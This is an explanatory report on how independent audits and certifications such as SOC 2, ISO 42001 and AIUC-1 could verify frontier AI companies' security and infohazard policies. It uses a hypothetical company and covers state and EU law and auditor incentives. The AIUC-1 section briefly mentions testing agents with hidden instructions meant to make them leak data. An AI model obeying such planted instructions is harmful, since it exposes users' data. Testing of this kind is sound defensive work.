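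Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

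The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit is much more useful to Brandt if its results are published than if only the company's board sees them. She could also read the safety framework Larkfield must publish, so she would know at least part of what the auditor measured the company against.

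The audit checks compliance with the act, so how much of a private policy the auditor examines depends on what the act covers. The framework must address cybersecurity, so an auditor would probably have to read Larkfield's security policy to check whether staff follow the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also strengthened the duties on internal whistleblower reporting. A full compliance audit could cover those too.

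LegiScan's summary doesn't list infohazard review among the framework's topics, but a company could voluntarily describe its review rules there. If Larkfield included its two-reviewer rule, the rule would immediately become legally enforceable in California and would fall within the Illinois audit in 2028, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out.

Other state laws deal with auditors. California has passed two, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One sets up working groups to write standards for AI auditors, and the other creates a state registry and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. These laws may improve audits, but they don't require AI companies to have them.

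### The European Union and Congress

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the independent verification in Illinois with parts of the Act and the California and New York laws, under which developers assess and disclose their own risk management.

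Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore know much more about a company than its customers do.

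The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators test models, so they might discover that Larkfield's model gives dangerous advice about viruses, but they would have no particular reason to open the company's register of research findings. The Commission can request documents and evaluate models itself, but the Act doesn't require it to examine every company's internal policies.

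In the United States, a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was then still before Congress, and two weeks later Duball described Congress as at an impasse on AI legislation and Trump as still opposed to it. OpenAI's support shows what one leading company says it would accept, but for now Brandt cannot rely on the bill.

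### Who may read each policy, and who must test it

The widest gap is in infohazard review. None of these laws specifically requires a company to have an infohazard review policy, show it to anyone outside or let anyone test it. Yet an outside examiner could add the most here, because the company has good reasons to keep part of the policy private and the public has no other way to check it.

The public gets a general description of a company's security measures, and the Illinois auditor will eventually examine them in more detail. The law also gives some employees a channel for reporting noncompliance and protects them when they use it, but until 2028 they will have to find out for themselves whether the channel works.

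The table covers legal duties in the United States, so it leaves out the White House accord, which is voluntary. The accord's auditors will examine controls on models.

| Policy | Who may read it | Who must test whether staff follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Infohazard review | Only people the company chooses | No one |
| Security | The public may read a redacted description of how the company protects unreleased weights; an Illinois auditor will probably need the full policy from 2028 | No one until 2028; then an Illinois auditor, for the practices in the published framework |
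| Noncompliance reporting | Certain employees must receive notice of their rights; the company decides whether to publish the policy | No one until 2028; then possibly an Illinois auditor, if the audit covers the act's duties on staff reports |

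## Can an auditor report publicly on a policy that readers may not see?

An accountant who follows the professional standards generally can't report publicly that Larkfield complied with a policy the public may not read. The standards require the criteria to be available to the people the report is for, and if Larkfield is measured against its own policy, the criteria are the text of that policy. The accountant can still report publicly on private controls if the criteria are public, or on a public summary of a private policy.

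### The rule on criteria

The Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a resort that advertises 300 sunny days a year. An examiner could confirm the number from weather records, but a tourist couldn't interpret it without knowing how many hours of sun make a day sunny. Brandt would have the same difficulty with a report that Larkfield had followed its infohazard policy in all material respects.

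Before accepting an engagement, an examiner under the IAASB standard must establish that the criteria are suitable and that the intended users will have access to them. The company can publish the criteria, or the company or the examiner can set them out clearly in a document that the users receive. Criteria that everyone understands, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, need not be published.

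The American rules are similar. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*, the international standard is the foundation for AT-C 105, which covers every American attestation, and AT-C 205, which covers examinations, the American name for engagements that give reasonable assurance. In 2020 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes these rules, added the direct examination, in which the company doesn't have to measure its own conduct or sign an assertion (AICPA, 2020). Larkfield couldn't use this to avoid the problem, because the client's side must still choose suitable criteria and determine that the intended users will have them, according to MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants.

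When criteria are available only to a small group, such as the parties to a contract, the IAASB requires the report to alert readers to this, and the examiner may also restrict the report to specific users. The American audit rule summarised in O'Reilly's *AU-C 905 Alert That Restricts the Use of the Auditor's Written Communication* is firmer. It requires a restriction when only specified parties have the criteria, or when only a limited number of users can be presumed to understand them. The American attestation standards contain a similar requirement.

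Suppose Larkfield shows its full infohazard policy to its board and a regulator. An examiner could measure the company's conduct against that text and report to both. If Larkfield wanted the same report for the general public, the examiner would have to ask for a change, such as publishing the rules, and decline to do the work as an assurance engagement if Larkfield refused. The IAASB makes an exception if a law requires the engagement, so a legislature could order an attestation against a secret policy, but the examiner could not then claim to have followed the standard.

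The IAASB also warns that vague wording, such as "performed by reference to ISAE 3000", may mislead readers, so Brandt should look for a plain statement that the examiner followed the standard. A consultant who isn't bound by these rules could publish a letter vouching for Larkfield's secret policy. The letter might be honest and well researched, but Brandt would have to find out for herself what rules the consultant had followed.

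Without the rule, Larkfield could get the same favourable sentence for a strict policy as for the one-line policy that only required researchers to log the date of each finding, and Brandt could not tell which she was relying on. The rule can still seem perverse, because it stops examiners from reassuring the public about the policies that outsiders know least about.

### Inside a SOC 2 examination

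Many technology companies already hire accountants to examine controls that the public never sees. These examinations often produce a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. Larkfield's security policy suits a SOC 2 report better than its infohazard policy does, because the AICPA designed SOC 2 for companies that run systems for customers.

Larkfield's managers would first write a description of the system, including the service it provides, the people and software involved, and the controls. They would also sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The AICPA publishes one set of criteria for the description and another, the trust services criteria, for the controls. Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, and ATPI (2025), a travel company, used both sets in their SOC 2 reports.

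The trust services criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time), confidentiality and privacy. Larkfield could choose to report on security alone. In the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), each criterion comes with "points of focus", features that managers and examiners may consider but don't have to work through one by one. A criterion might concern how a company grants and removes access but leave the company to choose the controls. Larkfield could meet it with its list of named employees and its quarterly recheck, and no outsider would need to see the names.

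The drawback of this flexibility is that many of the criteria require only that controls be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the company's commitments to customers and from how the system must function to honour them. Brandt can read the criteria, but she can't tell how demanding they were unless she also knows what Larkfield has promised.

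The examiner can then do either of two kinds of SOC 2 engagement:

- **Type 1** covers the description and the design of the controls. The examiner gives no opinion on whether the controls worked.
- **Type 2** also covers whether the controls worked throughout a stated period. The report describes the examiner's tests in detail and gives their results.

In a Type 2 examination, the examiner might compare each quarter's access list with personnel records to check that people who had left the company had lost their access to the model weights. The length of the period determines how many lists the examiner can test. ATPI's report covers only the three months from December 2024 to February 2025. Larkfield would recheck its list once in a period that short, so the examiner would have a single instance to test.

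Suppose the examiner reviews a full year and finds that the security team skipped the July recheck. The report would list this as an exception next to the test that revealed it. The opinion might still be favourable, because the examiner also considers whether another control made up for the missed recheck. If Larkfield's software automatically revokes access for anyone who leaves, the omission is less serious than if the recheck were the only safeguard.

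### When the opinion is not clean

An examiner who finds a material problem, or can't get enough evidence, has three alternatives to a clean opinion. The choice depends on whether the problem is pervasive. The IAASB calls a problem pervasive if it isn't confined to specific aspects of the subject, affects a substantial proportion of the subject, or is fundamental to readers' understanding.

A **qualified opinion** is favourable "except for" a stated problem that is material but not pervasive. An examiner might give one if the outside reviewer was away in March and five of Larkfield's sixty dangerous findings went out with only one sign-off. An **adverse opinion** means that the problem is both material and pervasive, as it probably would be if thirty of the sixty had gone out that way. In a **disclaimer**, the examiner gives no conclusion because too much evidence is missing and the possible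 effects are pervasive. If Larkfield refused to hand over its register of findings, the examiner would have to disclaim or withdraw, and if it withdrew, Brandt might have no report to read.

The international standard allows a clean opinion that could mislead readers. Suppose Larkfield's managers openly state that staff missed the second sign-off on thirty findings. If the terms of the engagement require an opinion on that statement, the examiner can give a clean one because the statement is true. The report must include a paragraph drawing attention to the failure, but a company could quote the opinion without it. Under AT-C 205, American examiners must give a qualified or adverse opinion on the conduct itself, not on the company's statement. Brandt should therefore check whether an opinion is about what Larkfield did or about how Larkfield described it.

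### What each kind of report reveals

Use of a SOC 2 report is restricted to customers, regulators and others who know enough about the system to interpret it. This limits who should rely on the report but doesn't prevent others from reading it. ATPI and Prog Leasing both host theirs on their websites.

In a SOC 3 report, the version for general use, the examiner gives an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests and results. Verisign's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC3)* deals with an unusually sensitive system, the one that puts cryptographic signatures on the root zone, the top level of the internet's address book. The report covers all of 2017 and contains the accountants' report, management's assertion and a description of the system. It is a useful precedent for Larkfield's security policy because Verisign could show the public that its controls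 met published criteria without revealing its keys. But Brandt wouldn't see the skipped July recheck in a SOC 3 report from Larkfield unless the lapse was serious enough to change the examiner's opinion.

SOC 2 and SOC 3 cover a particular system, which at Larkfield might be the service that customers use and not the network where researchers train new models. SOC for Cybersecurity covers a company's "enterprise-wide" programme for managing cybersecurity risk, according to AICPA's *SOC for Cybersecurity*. This wider coverage is an advantage for a company whose most valuable files may never be on the system its customers use. Anyone may use the report, which contains management's description of the programme and the examiner's opinion but no detailed list of tests.

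In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the examiner carries out a fixed list of checks and reports what each one found, without giving an opinion. American standards class this as an attestation, according to CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms. The IAASB, however, doesn't count it as assurance. Under *AT Section 201*, an older standard from the PCAOB, which regulates public companies' auditors in the US, the specified parties decide whether the checks are sufficient, and only they may use the report. The AICPA has since loosened its own version to permit reports for general use.

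At Larkfield, one procedure might be to compare the date of the second sign-off with the date the finding first left the team, for all sixty entries in the register of dangerous findings. The auditor might report that the sign-off came first in 58 cases. Brandt would probably learn more from those numbers than from a clean opinion. But she would have to judge for herself whether this was the right check, and the check would miss any finding that nobody had entered in the register.

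For an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the certification body first reviews an organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks in between. Anyone can buy the standard and read the certificate, which states what part of the organisation it covers. The company usually keeps the audit report private.

| Report | Benchmark | What it reveals | Who may rely on it |
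|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Public criteria | A description of the system and an opinion on the design of its controls | Customers and other informed parties |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Public criteria | The same, plus whether the controls worked over a period, with tests and exceptions | Customers and other informed parties |
| SOC 3 | Public criteria | An opinion on whether the controls worked, without the tests | Anyone |
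| SOC for Cybersecurity | Usually public criteria | A description of the company-wide programme and an opinion on its controls | Anyone |
| Agreed-upon procedures | A list of checks instead of criteria | Each check and its result, without an opinion | Named parties, or anyone if the examiner issues a general-use report |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A standard anyone can buy | The part of the organisation covered and the dates | Anyone |

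### Public criteria with private controls

Larkfield could apply the SOC 3 approach to its infohazard policy if somebody published criteria for infohazard review. The criteria might require a company to train researchers to recognise dangerous findings, have someone independent of the team approve any wider sharing, and record the reason for each decision. Larkfield would keep its reviewers' names, its detailed procedure and its annex of worked examples private. The examiner would read all of it and report whether the controls met the public criteria throughout the year.

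Brandt would then know which rules Larkfield had met. She could ask a biologist whether they were strict enough, and she could compare Larkfield with any other company whose examiner had used the same criteria. She wouldn't learn exactly how Larkfield met the rules, but for her purposes she may not need to.

An examiner could use the existing trust services criteria to report on how Larkfield guards a finding once reviewers have labelled it dangerous. The AICPA allows examiners to apply the criteria to a particular type of information, and the confidentiality category covers the protection of information "designated as confidential" from its creation to its disposal. But infohazard review can fail before a finding is labelled. For example, a researcher who doesn't realise that a result is dangerous might email it to forty colleagues. Nobody would have designated the result as confidential,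 so this could happen even if Larkfield protected labelled findings flawlessly.

Infohazard review therefore needs criteria of its own. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a recognised expert body issued them through an open process and they are relevant to what users need to know. If Larkfield wrote them, the examiner would have to scrutinise them more closely and reject any that would make the report misleading. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the client to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. Larkfield's own acknowledgement would mean little to Brandt, so the company would do better to publish a draft and invite comments from her agency and other customers.

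### A published summary, checked against the full policy

Larkfield could instead publish a two-page summary of its infohazard policy and have an examiner confirm that the summary is accurate. This would address the concern that the policy contains a hidden clause, such as one that lets the chief executive waive the second review.

The examiner would need public criteria for what counts as a fair summary. The criteria might require Larkfield to disclose every exemption, list everyone who can overrule the reviewers, and state which subjects the private sections cover. The SOC 2 description criteria serve a similar purpose for descriptions of computer systems. Without such criteria, an examiner could confirm that every sentence in the summary is true and still miss the waiver.

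An accurate summary doesn't show that anyone follows the policy. In the same engagement, Larkfield could also have the examiner test its conduct against the summary. The published rules would then be the criteria, so the examiner could report to the general public. If both conclusions were favourable, Brandt would know that the two-reviewer rule was real, that no hidden clause undermined it, and that staff had followed it in all material respects. This is probably the most informative option for a company acting alone, because Larkfield wouldn't have to wait for anyone else to write industry-wide criteria.

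A difficulty remains because the two-reviewer rule applies only to dangerous findings, which the private annex helps to define. If the annex lists only three pathogens, staff could follow the rule and still freely share work on a fourth. A biologist on the examiner's team could compare the annex with a public benchmark, such as a government's list of controlled pathogens, and the examiner could report whether the annex covers everything in that benchmark. Brandt would still have to rely on Larkfield's judgement about dangers too new to be on any list.

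### A private report with a public opinion

A company worried about leaks might prefer to give the full report to a few people and publish only the examiner's opinion. For instance, the board and a regulator might read Larkfield's policy, the tests and the exceptions, while Brandt would read only the one-sentence opinion on the website.

The similar pairing of SOC 2 and SOC 3 works because both reports use public criteria. If the benchmark is Larkfield's private policy, however, Brandt can't see the criteria and so can't be an intended user. The IAASB tells examiners to consider in advance whether a report is likely to reach people other than its intended users, so an examiner who knew that Larkfield was planning a press release would have good reason to refuse. Larkfield also couldn't display a badge alone, because an examiner who reports through a symbol must make the written report readily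 available too.

Even if an examiner not bound by these standards agreed to the arrangement, Brandt would learn only that someone had compared Larkfield's conduct with a policy she couldn't read and been satisfied. She would have more reason to trust the opinion if the full report had also gone to a regulator with the power to act on it, but she would then be relying on the regulator's judgement as much as on the examiner's.

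Her agency could instead ask to become a specified party. It would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the policy and receive the full report, as a large customer might with a SOC 2 report. The agency would then have better information than any public document could provide. But the rest of the public would gain nothing, and each new reader of the annex would slightly increase the chance of a leak.

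### The American standards under revision

The AICPA is revising its attestation standards, but the changes will come too late for the first audits of AI companies. Its Auditing Standards Board published one set of proposals in February 2026 and a related set in March, and had received 23 responses when comments closed on 30 June, according to AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). The compliance firm Bright Defense reported in *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) that the board was still discussing the responses in August and had issued no final standard. The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* gave 2027 as the expected year of adoption.

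The new rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. Accountants who follow AICPA standards when auditing AI companies under the White House accord or the Illinois act will therefore use the current rules at first, unless they adopt the new ones early.

The drafts would revise AT-C 105 and 205, among other sections, and add rules for reports on sustainability. Bright Defense describes stricter provisions on the relevance and reliability of evidence, and a requirement for examiners to consider fraud and suspected breaches of the law that affect the subject. These changes could make an examiner slower to accept a backdated sign-off at Larkfield, but they wouldn't help with secret criteria. The audit firm Grant Thornton objected in its *Comment* that parts of the proposal had an unnecessarily complex structure.

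Under a separate change to the AICPA's ethics rules, an examiner's external specialists will no longer count as members of the "attest engagement team" for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The definition of that team affects how firms apply the independence rules. If Larkfield's examiner hired an outside biologist to judge which findings were dangerous, the biologist would not be part of the team.

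The trust services criteria are on a different timetable. The current edition dates from 2017, and the AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* describes a forthcoming edition with a new structure, more attention to AI, and criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. The security consultancy Tevora says the release date is unknown. Criteria written specifically for those reports could be harder to adapt to something like Larkfield's research findings. The AI risks that KPMG lists for SOC reports include unreliable models, bias and poor data, but not the spread of dangerous research. Someone other than the AICPA will probably have to write the criteria for infohazard review.

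## What can a favourable report leave out?

An examiner could give Larkfield a clean opinion against public criteria, write nothing untrue, and still leave Brandt with a false belief about the company. The examiner is responsible only for what falls within the report's scope, which the company usually proposes.

### Where the boundaries fall

In a SOC 2 examination, managers describe a system and the examiner tests the controls over it. If Larkfield describes only the service that customers use, the examiner has no reason to visit the biologists. The examiner can also miss problems within the described system, because examiners often draw their samples from lists that the company supplies, which may be incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to obtain a complete inventory of a company's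 models and check it against the logs of training jobs. An examiner of infohazard review could likewise compare the register of dangerous findings with researchers' notebooks.

A report also covers only a fixed period. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 and another for 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, which together cover eighteen months without a gap. But a customer who read the newer report in early December 2026 would learn nothing about the previous five months, and an AI company can release a new model or rewrite a policy in that time. Companies often cover the months after a report's period with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but no examiner tests that statement.

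Larkfield also rents servers from a cloud provider and pays an outside laboratory to check some of its biologists' findings. Under what accountants call the carve-out method, Larkfield's report would name these services but exclude the subcontractors' controls from the examination. Under the inclusive method, the examiner would test those controls too. Carving out a large cloud provider is reasonable, because it probably has its own SOC 2 report that customers can request. The laboratory may have no report, yet it holds some of Larkfield's dangerous findings.

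Managers choose the controls as well as the system. Larkfield might list its quarterly review of who can access the model weights, but leave out an alarm for unusually large file transfers because it goes off so often that staff ignore it. The examiner must still judge whether the listed controls are enough to meet each criterion, so Larkfield can't leave out a control that a criterion depends on. But if no criterion covers a risk, Larkfield can leave out the controls for it. In *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article on accountants as evaluators of AI systems, the vendor first considers its own AI risks and what it wants to guard against. If the vendor overlooks a risk at this stage, an examiner may never look at it.

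A report may also cover the design of a control but not its operation. A Type 1 SOC 2 report always has this limit, and a Type 2 report can have it for controls that staff didn't need to use. If nobody at Larkfield reported a suspected breach all year, the examiner has no cases to test and can't tell whether the compliance officer would have answered within ten working days. A certificate can provide even less assurance. On a Google Cloud quality-management certificate, EY CertifyPoint (2026), the certifier, says that it does not intend to express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

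Executives can override a control without leaving an exception for the examiner to find. If Larkfield's infohazard policy lets the chief executive waive the second review, each waiver complies with the policy. If the policy has no such clause, the chief executive can pressure the outside reviewer to sign, and the file will contain both signatures. Financial auditors must treat management override as a risk in every company. An examiner at Larkfield could ask for a list of all waivers and interview the reviewers privately, but a reviewer who fears for their job may not speak up.

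### A clean report on the customer platform

Larkfield stores its model weights in two places. One copy runs on the customer platform, which answers queries from paying users. The other is on a research cluster, where staff train new models and keep their findings. Larkfield commissions a Type 2 SOC 2 report on security for the calendar year and describes the system as the customer platform and the servers that support it.

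The examiner finds that twelve employees can access the weights on the platform. The security team rechecked the access list every quarter, and nobody who left the company kept an account. The opinion is clean and the report contains no exceptions.

On the research cluster, 340 accounts can copy the same weights. The security team stopped rechecking these accounts in March, and nineteen of them belong to people who no longer work at Larkfield. The company has therefore broken its own security policy for most of the year. Nobody asked the examiner for an opinion on the cluster, so the examiner made no mistake. Larkfield then announces on its website that an independent auditor found its security controls effective throughout the year.

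A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will probably go for the easier one, so Brandt learns almost nothing from the report about how hard the weights are to steal. She does learn something about the safety of her agency's outbreak data, as long as the data stays on the platform. If Larkfield copies customers' queries to the cluster to improve its models, she can't rely on the report to judge the data's safety either.

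An auditor would find the gap by following the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, which call for confirming that a company's outside audits cover its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Larkfield could also define the scope by what it wants to protect, such as every copy of the weights. The examiner would then have to locate the copies and would soon find the cluster.

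### What the companies' certificates cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, mostly for products they sell to businesses. The table shows what they state about scope.

| Company | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Type 1 and Type 2, listed for commercial products | Listed for commercial products, without a precise boundary | Held since January 2025 for its "AI management system" |
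| OpenAI | Type 2, to June 2026, for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and other business products | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and other business products | Missing from its product list; outside sources report a certificate |
| Google | Gemini for Google Cloud | Gemini for Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |

OpenAI is the most precise of the three. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of eight business products are in scope for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a privacy standard, ISO 27701. Six are in scope for all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer-service agents, are each in scope for two. The page has no column for ISO 42001. StackPosture, an outside tracker, reported in *OpenAI* (2026) finding that certificate on the company's portal in June, and the think tank CEPA also lists OpenAI as a holder.

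Anthropic lists its credentials in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers readers to its portal for the documents. One clue to what these credentials cover comes from Texas, which certifies cloud services for its state agencies. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise inside the production environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 examiner assessed. For Google, the table relies on Google Cloud's documentation and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, neither of which mentions the research systems of Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models.

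None of these companies' scope statements mentions model weights, internal use of the company's own models, infohazard review or reports of broken safety commitments. Examiners may still have examined some of them, particularly at Anthropic, where the public list doesn't define the exact scope.

Some overlap is likely. A company has to keep a copy of the weights on the servers that handle customer requests, so a SOC 2 examiner has probably tested controls that protect that copy. The SOC 2 criteria also include whistleblower hotlines as a point of focus, and ISO 42001 has a control on reporting concerns about the organisation's AI. A clean report might therefore be weak evidence that a reporting channel exists, but much weaker evidence that an employee who reported a skipped safety test got an answer. The certificates give an outsider almost no evidence about infohazard review.

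### ISO 42001 tests a management system

To earn an ISO 42001 certificate, a company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, chooses controls, and audits itself. An outside certifier checks that this management system meets the standard and is in use. The company can leave out controls on the standard's list if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability.

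The standard leaves most of the hard decisions to the company. Google Cloud notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two companies could hold the certificate even if one accepted far more risk than the other. CEPA describes the certificate as evidence of a process for managing AI risks, but not a guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and reduce AI risks. Schellman, the firm that issued it, is overseen by an accreditation body, which gives the certificate more weight than a company's own statement. The announcement refers to the design, development and deployment of AI systems, but doesn't name any of the systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certificate but doesn't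 give its scope.

A certificate applies only to the scope the company defines. According to a compliance guide titled *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), the company must specify which AI systems the certificate covers, which stages of their life (such as development or deployment), and what role the company plays for each. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate for four named services. IBM obtained one for the management of its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Since a certificate can cover the models themselves, as IBM's does, AI companies could seek one for the models they are still training.

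### AIUC-1 tests a particular agent

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Schellman sells AIUC-1 assessments, so its account is more reliable on the procedure than on the standard's value.

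The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the agents' safeguards and helps the company fix them. It then tests the agents with realistic attacks, such as hidden instructions meant to make an agent leak data. Finally, an auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

The tests can be thorough but narrow in scope. KPMG (2026) put its aIQ Capture agent through more than 900 tests. The certificate covers only this agent, not KPMG's other AI tools. CFO Dive reports that the agent interviews the firm's own staff to collect their expertise, and quotes a KPMG executive as saying that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

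KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate covers aIQ Capture, which KPMG uses internally, so AI companies might also use AIUC-1 for their own internal agents. Larkfield could submit the agent that writes code on its research cluster, and Brandt would learn something about internal use that no SOC 2 report on the customer platform could cover. But the tests would cover how the agent behaves, not which researchers may read a dangerous finding or copy the weights.

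### The gap in SOC 2

The current SOC 2 criteria contain nothing specific to AI. An examiner can apply the general criteria for access controls to model weights, as to any valuable file, and the criteria for software changes to a new version of a model. None of the criteria requires the examiner to ask whether the model gives dangerous advice, or whether the company monitors its AI agents on its own network.

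In one of two steps that could help, the AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from such systems. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A business choosing an agent would get tests of the agent's behaviour and an examination of the vendor's ordinary controls. AIUC-1 also includes safeguards against misuse that threatens national security, so the certification covers more than customers' commercial concerns. But it centres on agents in use, and dangerous research can leak from a company that hasn't yet released one.

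Later that month, the AICPA published a draft update of the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). AI companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, so any auditors who start with SOC 2 will have only the existing criteria.

### Is a narrow scope legitimate?

A company can have good reasons to keep the scope narrow. Most people who request a SOC 2 report are customers who want to know whether the service they pay for will protect their data. Examining the research cluster too would cost more, take longer and cover something they didn't ask about. An examiner with fewer systems to cover can also test each one more thoroughly. A report on one product doesn't mislead customers if it states plainly that it covers only that product.

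Similarly, under the international attestation standard, an examiner may report on part of a larger subject but should consider what the company wants to exclude and why. Larkfield could justify excluding the research cluster from a report for platform customers, but the same exclusion would be much harder to justify in a report meant to support its claim that all staff follow the security policy.

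This defence works well for OpenAI's product list, where a customer can look up a product and see whether an audit covers it. OpenAI explains that a blank means "not in scope or not applicable". But the list has rows only for products, so research systems and internal use have no row where a blank could appear. A customer checking on ChatGPT Enterprise doesn't need those rows, but someone in Brandt's position does, and she could easily read the whole page without realising they were missing.

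Companies also tend to drop plain statements when they advertise their results. Anthropic hoped that its ISO 42001 certificate would reassure the public of "our strong commitment to AI safety". That is a much broader subject than the management system the certificate covers, and the announcement didn't give that system's boundary. A company that uses a report to support a claim about safety should name the main things the examiner left out. Larkfield could do this in one sentence: "The examiner did not test our research cluster, which also holds the model weights." Brandt would then know to ask who can copy the weights.

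## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Even if the scope covered every copy of Larkfield's model weights, Larkfield would still choose the examiner and pay the fee. Researchers in India found that auditors working under this arrangement often filed false reports, and that changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors eliminated most of them.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme's rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off any that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

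Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the ordinary rules. For the other half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
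- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit. Plants under the ordinary rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was less than the work usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

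The engineers also took readings at plants under the ordinary rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the engineers' readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

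The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly about the plants in the reformed group. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new incentives, not from better auditors.

Pollution at the reformed plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

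The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A flat fee doesn't stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor if they can still choose their own, and an auditor can collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checks the readings.

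### Eight per cent fewer violations

The effect of payment looks smaller in factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits by one large firm, which checked whether 5,819 factories in 66 countries followed their customers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The firm's auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the customer paid, or about 5.9 per audit compared with 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

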